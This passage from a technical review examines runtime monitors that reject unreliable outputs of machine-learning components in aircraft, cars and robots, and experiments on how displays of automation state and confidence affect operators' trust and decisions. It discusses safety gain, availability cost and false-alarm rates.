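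### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each kind on a model that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. The model learned from 6,410 synthetic pictures of 22 runways, made with Google Earth Studio. The test set had 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 other runways, each showing one runway. The model was correct if it outlined the runway accurately and outlined nothing else, and it was wrong on 20.2% of the test pictures.

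The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's recorded position and attitude with the range for a normal approach. It could not check the weather, which the ODD also covers, because the data did not include it. The OOD monitor measured four properties of each picture, such as how bright it was and how much edge detail it had, and rejected pictures with values that were rare in training. The OMS monitor compared values from the model's last layer with those from correct detections in training. The system used an answer only if all three monitors accepted it.

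Three measures describe the result, each as a share of all the pictures. Safety gain is the share on which the model is wrong and the monitor rejects its answer. Residual hazard is the share on which the model is wrong and the monitor accepts. Availability cost is the share on which the model is right and the monitor rejects. For every 1,000 pictures, the three monitors together gave these results:

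| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | 97 (safety gain) | 105 (residual hazard) | 202 |
| Model right | 311 (availability cost) | 487 | 798 |
| Total | 408 | 592 | 1,000 |

The monitors almost halved the residual hazard, from 0.202 to 0.105, but largely by rejecting 408 of the 1,000 pictures. Rejecting the same number at random would have removed about 82 of the errors, only 15 fewer than the monitors did. The model was still wrong on 105 of the 592 accepted pictures, or 17.7%, which is only slightly below the 20.2% error rate without monitors.

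| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| ODD and OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

Since the model was wrong on 20% of all the pictures, the ODD and OOD monitors picked out errors only slightly better than chance. The OMS monitor was clearly better. These measures are a little unfair to the ODD monitor because they count a correct answer outside the ODD as a loss, even though engineers never intended the model for use there.

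Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other. The three separate safety gains add up to 0.127, and the combined gain was 0.097, so the monitors mostly caught different errors. But the researchers conclude that the system is not yet available often enough for safety-critical use.

### Why the ranking reversed on damaged pictures

In a second test, Dario and colleagues used software to damage the same pictures in five ways, each at three levels of severity. The ODD monitor could not detect the damage because the aircraft's recorded position and attitude stayed the same. Four of the fifteen results show how the other two monitors differed.

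| Damage | Model errors | OOD safety gain | OOD availability cost | OMS safety gain | OMS availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.311 | 0.050 | 0.076 |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.062 | 0.108 |
| Light noise | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.679 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Heavy noise | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.047 | 0.085 |

On the undamaged pictures, the OMS monitor matched the OOD monitor's safety gain at less than half the cost. Under heavy noise, the OOD monitor caught every error and the OMS monitor caught only 6%. The OOD monitor directly measures properties that noise changes, while the OMS monitor relies on values from inside the model, which noise disturbs. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend rejecting clearly abnormal pictures first and using the OMS monitor on the rest.

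The OOD monitor scored perfectly under heavy noise, but it did so by rejecting every picture. It also rejected nearly every picture under light noise, although the model was right on 68% of them. Under medium frosted blur, the model was wrong on only 31% of the pictures the monitor rejected, so rejecting pictures at random would have been better.

Dario and colleagues consider frequent rejection acceptable because such damage is rare in practice. This argument is more convincing for a faulty camera than for fog, which is common at some airports. Synthetic damage may also be easier to detect than real damage, because the software altered whole pictures and the OOD monitor measures properties of whole pictures. A smear of dirt covering only the runway might hardly change those properties.

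### Unfamiliar inputs are not always errors

The results under light noise fit the argument in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) that researchers should judge monitors by how well they discard wrong predictions. A model can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. In the paper's experiments on popular datasets, judging monitors by how well they detect unfamiliar inputs could be misleading.

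The distinction also affects how engineers build monitors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that a model usually misclassifies some of its own training examples. If engineers train a monitor to treat every training example as safe, it learns to accept some errors. Guérin and colleagues got better monitors by removing the misclassified examples first, and Dario and colleagues did the same for their OMS monitor.

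There are still reasons to detect unfamiliar inputs. To test whether a monitor catches wrong predictions, engineers need examples with known answers, and they have few of these for conditions they did not foresee. A correct prediction in such conditions may also be luck. European aviation guidance calls for monitoring both the ODD and out-of-distribution inputs.

### Tests in flight and at roadworks

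DLR tested its air-taxi landing monitor on twelve real flights, all but the first over mannequins that stood in for people (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025, *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*). On six flights, the researchers deliberately broke a limit of the ODD, for example by flying at 80 metres instead of 50 or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. They labelled 587 of the 6,993 recorded images by hand and compared the person detector's results with and without the images from outside the ODD.

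| | All images | Images within the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of detections that were real) | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Recall (share of mannequins detected) | 0.51 | 0.87 |

The detector missed about half the mannequins overall but only 13% within the ODD, which is good evidence that the ODD's limits matter. The improvement would be smaller in routine service, where far fewer than half the flights would break a limit. Precision and recall also don't reflect the lost availability, because they don't count the correct detections that the monitor discarded.

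On the last flight, Torens and colleagues put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are) hardly changed, but the edge score fell to at most 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 on the other flights. Any threshold between those values would separate the images perfectly, but it would be chosen after seeing the results, and the test covered only one fault on one flight. The researchers describe the simulated fault as easy to detect, and they did not test the method on milder blur.

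Evidence that monitors can detect a car leaving its ODD at roadworks is weaker. Subramanian, Sajikumar and Büker (2026), in *Operational Design Domain Exit Detection and Risk Assessment for Roadworks Scenarios*, trained a camera model to recognise objects such as those found at roadworks. For each frame, their software calculates the distance to the nearest such object, the probability that there are roadworks, and a risk score that also takes workers and their vehicles into account. They tested it with roadworks ahead on a straight road and with roadworks just after a turn, and it detected the ODD exit in advance. The evaluation was qualitative, so it does not establish how often the software would miss roadworks or give a false alarm.

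### Failure detectors for robots

The largest group of recent tests covers failure detectors for robot policies, which are neural networks that turn camera images, and often a written instruction, into movements. The detectors score each moment of a run (one attempt at a task) and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold, which researchers usually set from successful runs.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* tested a detector called FIPER on three simulated and two real tasks. Its accuracy averaged 78%, ranging from 66% for sorting blocks to 96% for pushing a chair. Four earlier methods averaged 61% to 69%. Accuracy here is the mean of the share of failures flagged and the share of successful runs not flagged, so 50% is no better than chance.

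Detectors can become unreliable when conditions differ from those used to set their thresholds. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested an existing detector, SAFE, on runs with clutter, new objects and other changes. It then added altered scenes and reworded instructions to the data used to train the detector and set its threshold. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, averaged over nine threshold settings.

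| Method | Simulated π0 | Simulated OpenVLA | Real π0 | Real π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Always predict failure | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE for all four robot policies, but on the real robot running π0, both did worse than a rule that always predicts failure. That rule scored 0.73, which implies that about 58% of the runs failed. A constant alarm scores well when most runs fail, but it would be useless to an operator.

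When a monitor's threshold is set for 5% false alarms, the rate can be higher on new runs. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors set this way on simulated robot arms. A simple monitor that counts the steps since the arm last moved gave 7.25% false alarms on new runs, and a detector similar to SAFE gave 26.5%.

They also found that detectors can score well just by flagging long runs. All 262 failures in their data ran until the limit of 220 steps, so a program that only counted steps separated failures from successes perfectly. When they used only the early part of each run, the movement monitor's AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks failures above successes, fell from 0.979 to 0.637. *FailureSpot* (2026) plots accuracy against the time of detection, which makes it easier to spot a detector that is accurate only because it waits.

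Small test sets are another weakness. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets each task's threshold at the highest score in 19 successful runs and tests it on 20 more. Even if none of those 20 caused a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

### Why most alerts can be false

Faults are much more common in test sets than in most routine operation. Suppose that 1 case in 1,000 is a departure from the operating envelope, and that a monitor catches 95% of departures and gives a false alarm in 2% of normal cases. In 100,000 cases, the results would be:

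| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Departure | 95 | 5 |
| Normal | 1,998 | 97,902 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alerts, about 4.5%, are real. If the operator needs ten seconds to check each one, finding one real departure takes nearly four minutes of checking. In general:

share of alerts that are real = pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of cases that are departures, d is the share of departures the monitor catches, and f is its false-alarm rate. In a test set where half the cases are departures, 98% of the same monitor's alerts would be real.

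Catching every departure would raise the share of real alerts only from 4.5% to 4.8%, whereas halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 8.7%. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be just under 0.1%. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor meets this rate, engineers would need to test it on about 3,000 independent normal cases with no false alarms.

The lack of an alert is more informative. Only 5 of the 97,907 cases without an alert are departures, or about 1 in 20,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 of all cases.

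A low share of real alerts is tolerable if responding to a false one costs little. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated when it is worth stopping and restarting a robot after an alarm. They assumed that a typical successful run costs a tenth as much as resetting the robot. In their main tests, 11% to 14% of runs failed. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would cost more than it saved if its false-alarm rate exceeded a threshold of 2.0% to 3.3%, depending on the policy and the timing of the false alarms.

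The movement monitor did much worse than a perfect detector. For one policy, its alarms on failed runs came at step 133 on average, so each saved only 87 steps, or 0.09 of a reset. A false alarm added the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, because the robot had to reset and try again, so one false alarm cancelled the savings from about 14 correct ones. To avoid a net loss, the monitor's false-alarm rate could be no higher than 1%, but it was 7.25%.

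These limits depend on the assumed costs. In every failure in the data, the robot ran out of time, so stopping early saved time but prevented no damage. If the robot might injure someone, it would be worth accepting many more false alarms. Monitors are also more useful when failures are common. With a deliberately weakened policy that failed in 34% of runs, the SAFE-style detector did reduce the total cost in some tests.

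### Reducing false alarms

Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring several alerts in a row or agreement between monitors. If all errors were independent, these rules would greatly change the results for the monitor above.

| Alert rule | Departures caught | False-alarm rate | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor, one frame | 95% | 2% | 4.5% |
| One monitor, three frames in a row | 86% | 0.0008% | 99% |
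| Both of two monitors | 90% | 0.04% | 69% |
| Either of two monitors | 99.8% | 4% | 2.5% |

In practice, successive frames are not independent. Glare that affects a camera in one frame will probably still be there in the next two. If half of the monitor's false alarms had causes that lasted for three frames, the three-frame rule would reduce its false-alarm rate only to about 1%, and about 8% of alerts would be real. The runway experiment can't show how large this effect is, because Dario and colleagues judged every picture separately.

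Waiting for more frames also delays the alert. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) requires three consecutive frames above the threshold. For one policy, each frame covers ten robot steps, so the third frame comes 20 steps after the first. FIPER adds up scores over a short sliding window. Compared with judging single moments, this greatly reduced false alarms and delayed detection only slightly. Adding up scores from the whole run could improve accuracy but made detection much slower.

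Subramanian and colleagues smooth their roadworks scores by mixing each new score with the previous average. Suppose a car does this for ten frames a second and gives each new score a weight of 20%. If the roadworks probability jumps from 0 to 1 as the car comes round a bend, the smoothed value takes 11 frames to pass 0.9. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 15 metres in that time.

Combining monitors involves a similar trade-off. FIPER has one monitor for unfamiliar camera images and another for uncertainty about the robot's next actions. Using several kinds of threshold, the researchers compared raising an alarm only when both monitors trigger with raising one when either does.

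| Alarm rule and threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm | Average alarm time, as share of maximum run length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, varying threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both, conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either, constant threshold | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either, varying threshold | 100% | 95% | 2% |

Requiring both monitors to agree reduced false alarms but delayed the alarm. With the varying threshold, the either-monitor rule caught every failure almost immediately, but only because it raised an alarm on nearly every run. The most cautious combination in the table gave false alarms in 16% of successful runs, above the researchers' targets of 1% to 10%. The conformal guarantee behind those targets covers only familiar conditions, but the tests also included changed objects and starting positions.

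A graded response makes each false alarm less disruptive. In DLR's design, a warning light comes on when the monitor rejects an image, and counters show the pilot how many it has rejected in total and in the last 30 seconds. The pilot can treat a single rejection as noise and abort the landing if the count climbs. The camera picture stays visible, so the pilot can also check it for people. Torens and colleagues have not yet connected the monitor to the autopilot.

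Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tried a milder response to alarms than a reset. The robot pauses, releases the object if necessary, pulls back and continues. This cut the extra cost of acting on alarms by a factor of 3 to 13, but in the main tests no monitor was clearly better than never intervening. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of the eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms on new runs.

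Late alarms were part of the problem. For the policy whose alarms came at step 133, only 34 of 66 failed runs had any point from which continuing or using the recovery script was likely to succeed. In half of those 34 runs, the last such point came by step 64.

None of these tests measured how an operator would respond to the alarms. Unlike a script, a person can recognise a false alarm from the camera picture, but may respond too late to an alarm that leaves just enough time for the script.

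## Experiments on showing operators state and confidence

Unlike a recovery script, a person may ignore an alarm, misread it or trust it too much, so researchers give pilots, drivers and other operators simulated tasks and vary what the display shows about the autonomous system. In most experiments, people did better when the display showed what the system was doing or its level of confidence. The benefit seems to depend on operators getting this information before they have to act, and on their having other information that the system lacks. Without that, displaying confidence can change their trust but not improve their decisions.

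### What pilots knew about their cockpit modes

In the early 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated airliner with a highly automated cockpit. Fourteen had already flown such aircraft in service, and six were training to switch to them. The researchers built in events that required the pilots to understand the automation's modes and questioned them during the flight.

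| Task or question | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Predict the two main mode indications during the take-off run | 5 expected both, 12 expected one, 3 expected neither |
| Give the height below which the go-around mode becomes available | 5 knew it |
| Name the three ways to leave the approach mode after it has captured the runway's guidance beams | 3 named all three, 7 named none |
| Abort a take-off while the autothrottle controls engine power | 4 responded correctly |

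In the aborted take-off, 13 pilots did not understand how the autothrottle behaves. Another three knew the facts but could not apply them in time, a problem Sarter and Woods call inert knowledge. One of the four who responded correctly did not seem to fully understand why the response worked.

Another event tested whether pilots noticed the loss of the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The simulator cut the beam at about 3,000 feet, and the only sign on the main display was that the glideslope indication and the guidance bars disappeared. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display. Sarter and Woods concluded that removing a symbol may be a poor way to signal a problem. They did not time the responses precisely or test an alternative, such as a message that the beam was lost.

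Experience helped with routine operation. Five of the six converting pilots at least once entered a new target and then forgot to engage the mode that would use it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But experienced pilots also had gaps in their knowledge and were often unaware of them. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

The study identified where pilots lost track of modes, but it could not measure how much a better display would help because all 20 used the same displays. Pilots would make fewer of these errors on an ordinary flight, because Sarter and Woods deliberately chose rare and difficult events.

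### Showing an agent's plan, reasons and forecast

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which adapts Endsley's three levels of awareness to describe what a more informative display should contain. Level 1 shows the agent's goal, status and current action. Level 2 adds its reasoning, including the constraints it is working under. Level 3 adds what it expects to happen and how uncertain that is. For a delivery drone, the three levels might read "waiting to descend", "wind above limit" and "wind likely to drop within two minutes".

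Mercado and colleagues, in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), tested three levels of transparency. Participants gave orders to a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission a software agent recommended a first and a second plan. Every participant completed eight missions at each level. Their performance, trust in the agent and ratings of its usability all rose with transparency. Neither workload nor response time increased.

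The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions because it did not account for outside information, such as the commander's intent. An operator who always followed it would have been right in only 15 of the 24 missions. To do better, participants had to recognize when the agent was wrong, and seeing its reasons probably helped them notice what it had left out. The result may not apply to operators who know no more than the agent does.

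Other experiments have found drawbacks to transparency. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier work in which extra information raised workload, took longer to process or distracted people from critical details. The information could also lower trust if people could not interpret it or act on it.

Their own task shows why some extra information is still worth having. A participant searches 15 buildings with advice from a robot that surveys each one first. A search takes 7 seconds in heavy armour and 3 seconds in light armour, plus a 20-second penalty in light armour if there are gunmen inside. The least transparent robot reports only whether gunmen are present and which armour to wear. If it reports none and there is a 10% chance that it is wrong, light armour takes 3 + 0.1 × 20 = 5 seconds on average, so it is the better choice. If the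 chance is 30%, light armour takes 9 seconds on average and heavy armour is better. At 20%, the two take equally long. A participant who sees only "no gunmen" cannot tell these cases apart, but the next most transparent robot also shows a bar with the level of danger.

Akash and colleagues proposed varying the amount of information shown to participants as their trust and workload change. They inferred trust from whether participants followed the advice and workload from how long they took to respond. They concluded that adjusting transparency in this way can optimise the joint performance of person and machine. However, operators might find a changing display harder to learn than a fixed one.

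The wider evidence is closer to Mercado and colleagues' result. In a 2022 systematic review, Koen van de Merwe and colleagues found that transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding to workload when people supervised an agent or responded to its proposals. In 2024, the same group reported that ship's navigators had better situation awareness when they could see more of an autonomous collision-avoidance system's reasoning. The reviewed experiments used different tasks and definitions of transparency, so they support a general tendency but not a single effect size. The workload results probably conflict partly because some displays save the operator from working something out, while others only add more to read.

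### A changing confidence reading for pilots

Experiments on displaying confidence also began in the cockpit. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a neural network that helped pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots, in two groups of 15, each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other saw a continually updated measure of its confidence.

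Pilots with the updated reading had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response if it did not work. Reversing quickly can be vital because ice on the tail and ice on the wings can require opposite control movements.

An overall reliability figure does not help a pilot decide whether to trust an aid in a particular case. Suppose half the cases are easy and the aid gets 95% of them right, while the other half are hard and it gets 45% right. The aid is right 70% of the time overall, but a pilot who knows only that figure has no basis for treating easy and hard cases differently. The pilots in the experiment could also check the advice against the aircraft's response, so the aid was not their only source of information.

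### Drivers who saw the car's uncertainty

*Automation Transparency*, a 2019 paper by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, tested a confidence display on drivers. Thirty-four people rode in a simulated automated car along a motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes while doing a visual search task on a tablet. One group had a display with an animated heartbeat and a number, which rose from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog. The screen flashed red for half a second whenever the rate increased. The other group had no uncertainty display.

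At the end of the drive, the car prompted the driver to take over because a stopped vehicle was 7 seconds ahead. Visibility was about 91 metres, which the car covered in about 3 seconds, so if the car kept its speed, the stopped vehicle would come into view about 4 seconds after the prompt.

| Measure | With display | Without display | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s | 0.77 standard deviations |
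| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² | 0.96 standard deviations |
| Time to first steering or pedal input | 2.09 s | 2.36 s | Not statistically significant |

Although the display group did not react much faster, they took over more safely, probably because they were already watching the road. In the 40 seconds before the request, when the fog was thickest, the share of time they spent looking at the tablet fell by 22 percentage points from the previous 40 seconds, and the share spent looking at the road rose by the same amount. The other group's attention did not change significantly. Drivers with the display also answered more questions about the surrounding traffic correctly when the simulation froze midway through the drive, and they were the only group whose trust ratings fell as visibility got worse.

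The display also had drawbacks. Drivers who had it reported more effort and spent about 12% of their time looking at it before the takeover request. They solved fewer search tasks than the other group, even in clear air. Several disliked having to keep checking the display for changes.

The conditions favoured a confidence display because the heartbeat tracked the fog perfectly and the only failure came when it showed the greatest uncertainty. Everyone met the fog in the same order, so the effects of fog and time on task are hard to separate. Drivers without the display could have seen the fog by looking up, which suggests the display helped mainly by prompting people to look.

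Kunze and colleagues compare their results with two earlier experiments. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (2013), Beller, Heesen and Vollrath showed drivers a simple, uncertain-looking face in unclear situations, which increased the time to collision. In the same year, Tove Helldin and colleagues used seven bars to show the car's uncertainty. Drivers with the bars spent longer looking away from the road than drivers without them, but took over faster.

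This partly conflicts with the heartbeat experiment, in which drivers with the display did less of their search task and were not significantly faster. Kunze and colleagues suggest that the search task kept both groups alert, which would have reduced any difference in speed. The heartbeat display also needed frequent checks, which would have slowed the search task. In both cases drivers may have divided their attention according to the display. That works when the display is right, but a driver who looks away because of a wrongly confident reading is worse off than one with no reading.

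### When trust changes but accuracy does not

Showing a system's confidence can improve decisions only if somebody can do better than the system when its confidence is low. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy demonstrated this in 2020 with people who predicted strangers' incomes from census data with a model's help. Participants followed the model more when it showed high confidence than when it showed low confidence, but their final decisions were no more accurate, largely because people and the model found the same cases difficult.

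Suppose a model decides 100 cases, 70 with high confidence and 30 with low confidence. It is right on 90% of the high-confidence cases and 60% of the low-confidence ones. An operator who responds perfectly to the confidence display accepts the model's decisions on the 70 high-confidence cases and decides the other 30 personally.

| Who decides the 30 doubtful cases | Accuracy on those cases | Correct decisions out of 100 |
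|---|---|---|
| The model | 60% | 81 |
| An operator who finds them equally hard | 60% | 81 |
| An operator with extra information | 80% | 87 |
| An operator who finds them harder | 50% | 78 |

This difference could explain why several of the results seem to conflict. Mercado and colleagues' participants knew things that the agent did not, and McGuirl and Sarter's pilots could feel how the aircraft responded. In the income task, people had little to add. For an operator of the invented drone, a camera picture may therefore be as important as the confidence figure, because the operator can use it to judge separately whether the ground is clear.

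Task difficulty has a similar effect. In *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, Fukuchi and Yamada (2023) showed crowdworkers 60 images of distorted letters and digits. For each image, workers either typed the characters themselves or handed the image to an AI that was right about half the time. The AI was trained on only two of the four image styles, so people could often read what it could not. In this task, showing the AI's confidence helped workers decide when to hand over an image. When the software chose at random whether to show the confidence, workers' choices got worse the less often it was shown.

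### How much time people need to use the information

A confidence figure that arrives too late may not affect the decision. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied how drivers respond to an automated car's suggestions when choosing a route, overtaking and avoiding a collision. They asked 315 people to rate the gain or loss from each possible outcome, then used those ratings to judge drivers' decisions in two simulator experiments with 54 participants each.

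The best decision was the one with the highest expected gain, given how often the car's suggestions were right. With more than 3.5 seconds to decide, drivers made close to the best choices. With less time, they tended to choose a simple, cautious action whatever the car suggested, such as always swerving to avoid a possible collision. The measure reflects what people value rather than how many crashes they would have, and the 3.5-second limit may differ for other tasks. Still, the result fits the fog experiment, where drivers had the uncertainty display for the whole drive, so they were already prepared when the car asked them to take over and did not need to read a number then.

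### Symbols, numbers, sounds and timing

The driving experiments tested displays that used a face, bars, or a heartbeat with a number. They involved different cars, tasks and failures, so comparing their results cannot show which format works best. Kunze and colleagues argue against using faces to show several levels of uncertainty, because people find it hard to tell similar expressions apart. They found that drivers' trust and behaviour changed step by step with the heartbeat, which suggests that drivers can use more than two levels of uncertainty.

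Operators can also ignore a display that is easy to understand. Fukuchi and Yamada describe an experiment by Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada in which a reliability indicator was always on screen, but people who relied on the system too much did not change their behaviour. An additional signal that prompted them to reconsider helped.

Fukuchi and Yamada built on this by showing confidence only when it was likely to improve the worker's decision. Their software predicts how likely a worker is to hand an image to the AI with and without the confidence figure, and compares both predictions with the AI's chance of success. Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of reading an image correctly. If the worker has a 60% chance of handing it over without the figure and a 15% chance with it, showing the figure reduces the mismatch from 50 percentage points to 5. If the worker has only a 12% chance of handing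 it over without the figure, the mismatch is already 2 points, so the software can leave the figure out.

With this method, workers' choices stayed about as good even when the software showed its confidence less often. However, the researchers did not randomly assign workers to the selective and random versions. They compared 52 new participants with people from an earlier round, so differences between the two groups may have contributed to the result. The method's statistical effect was also small.

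In a pilot test, Fukuchi and Yamada found that the AI's raw confidence score guided workers better than an estimate of the AI's probability of success. They think this was because the estimates clustered near 0% and 100%, while the raw scores were more spread out. So an uncalibrated score may still help an operator compare cases.

Operators can hear alerts without looking at a screen, but there is little evidence that sound helps. Zhang and colleagues tested voice alerts with three levels of urgency, depending on how far a driver's choices were from the best ones. The alerts improved decisions, and the researchers considered the added mental effort acceptable, but only eight people took part. A follow-up that combined voice and visual cues had four participants. Fukuchi and Yamada caution that a robot that announces its confidence every time could become annoying.

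### What readers infer from a language model's words

Users of language models often judge an answer's reliability from its wording. In 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues measured the gap between a model's internal confidence in its answers and readers' confidence in them. Readers generally overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, the gap narrowed and readers got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

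The wording used to express uncertainty can change its effect. Sunnie Kim and colleagues reported in 2024 on an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions with or without help from a simulated AI search engine. When the engine's answers included first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect.

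Both experiments used separate questions and answers, whereas the operator of a software agent must follow a long series of actions. The operator may also have less time to look for a second opinion. Matching the words to the model's confidence helps only if that confidence is reasonably accurate, which it was not in Lin and colleagues' tests of agents on long household tasks.

In experiments published in 2024, Jingshu Li and colleagues gave participants advice from an AI whose stated confidence was too high, too low or well calibrated. Miscalibrated confidence led people to rely on the AI when they should not have, or to reject good advice, and made their decisions worse. Most participants did not notice the miscalibration. Telling them about it helped them notice, but they then trusted the AI so little that their decisions were no better. Warning operators that "confidence may be inaccurate"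 is therefore a poor substitute for correcting the figure.

### False alarms and missed hazards

People respond differently to false alarms and missed alerts. In *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues, 2022), students played a Tetris game while a simulated car drove. The drive included eight events, such as a deer in the road or a bus stopping suddenly. For one group, the car gave a correct takeover request each time. For another, four of the eight requests were false alarms. For the third, the car gave no request for four of the eight hazards. Participants rated their trust every 25 seconds.

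| Takeover requests | Participants | Average trust, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight true | 16 | 7.97 |
| Four true, four false | 22 | 7.70 |
| Four true, four missed | 21 | 5.60 |

Missed hazards reduced trust by more than two points. Trust also fell slightly after false alarms, but that drop could have been due to chance. Judging by the reported statistics, the type of error accounted for about half of the variation in trust.

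False alarms caused little disruption in this experiment because a participant could pause the game, take over, find nothing wrong and resume. The researchers had also told this group to expect false alarms. Each false alarm is more disruptive for a remote operator who has to leave one vehicle to check another.

A single trust rating can also hide the difference between two reactions that Joachim Meyer distinguished in 2001. Compliance is acting when an alert sounds, and reliance is carrying on with something else when it does not. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, and missed hazards mainly reduce reliance. A driver who rates their trust in a car at 7.7 out of 10 may still respond more slowly to its next alarm. The comparison does not rule this out because it covered trust ratings, not response times.

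Earlier laboratory work suggests that people do respond less to unreliable alarms. James Bliss and colleagues reported in 1995 that most participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real, answering about half if half were real. If an operator did this with the example monitor, whose alerts were real only 4.5% of the time, and couldn't otherwise tell which were real, they would respond to about 4 of its 95 real alerts. This is an extreme extrapolation, because operators can often check a camera picture, but it shows why an experiment in which half the alarms are real is weak evidence of how people would respond when nearly all are false.

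### How trust changes after a failure

People adjust their trust unevenly as they gain experience. In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (Liu, Akash and colleagues, 2021), online participants watched an automated car approach ten intersections and could press a key to indicate that they wanted to take over. At some intersections, the car braked late and hard instead of smoothly.

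The researchers analysed the 138 participants whose drives had a suitable pattern of good and bad stops. Trust rose gradually during good driving and fell sharply after the first bad stop. It then recovered more slowly than it had first risen. In one version of the drive, the second bad stop had a smaller effect than the first.

Participants differed widely around these averages. Liu and colleagues divided them into confident and sceptical groups. The confident group started with higher trust, lost it more slowly and had more of it during the recovery. The same confidence reading might therefore usefully warn one operator but lead another to stop using the system.

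People's reports can also differ from their behavior. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 42 students first watched ten videos in which an automated car either always succeeded or always failed. They then watched 20 more in which it failed once, four times or six times. Each video paused for nine seconds so they could decide whether to take over.

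Participants' trust ratings quickly adjusted to the car's actual performance, whichever ten videos they had seen first, but their decisions did not fully adjust. Those who had first seen only failures agreed with the car less often and were less likely to change their minds after seeing what it did.

Agreement here measures how often a participant's decision to take over, or not, matched whether the car went on to fail, so high agreement does not mean good judgement. In the version with one failure in 20 videos, someone who never took over would score 95% while missing the only failure. The result is better evidence that early experience has a lasting effect on behaviour than that overtrust helps. It also means researchers should not judge a display only by asking people how much they trust the system.

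Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, argue that when people receive AI advice under time pressure, appropriate reliance depends on their initial trust and how they revise it when the system's performance changes or other sources contradict its advice. A display can support appropriate reliance by showing how the system's recent judgements turned out alongside its current confidence.

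### Rare failures and long shifts

Participants in these experiments met far more failures than most operators do.

| Experiment | Failures or errors |
|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues, unmanned vehicles | Wrong advice in 9 of 24 missions |
| Ayoub and colleagues, takeover requests | Errors in 4 of 8 events for two of the groups |
| Liu and colleagues, intersections | Bad stops at 2 to 4 of 10 intersections in the drives analysed |
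| Kunze and colleagues, fog | One failure in 20 minutes |

Frequent failures let researchers collect enough data in an hour, but participants learn to expect them. Kunze and colleagues acknowledge that even one failure in 20 minutes is more often than a real system would fail, and their drivers had already practised several emergencies. They cite earlier research in which people detected a smaller share of failures when failures were rarer. An operator who has seen no failures for months may respond much more slowly than the experiments suggest. A display that prompts such an operator to look could help more than it did in the simulator, or the operator might have stopped noticing it.

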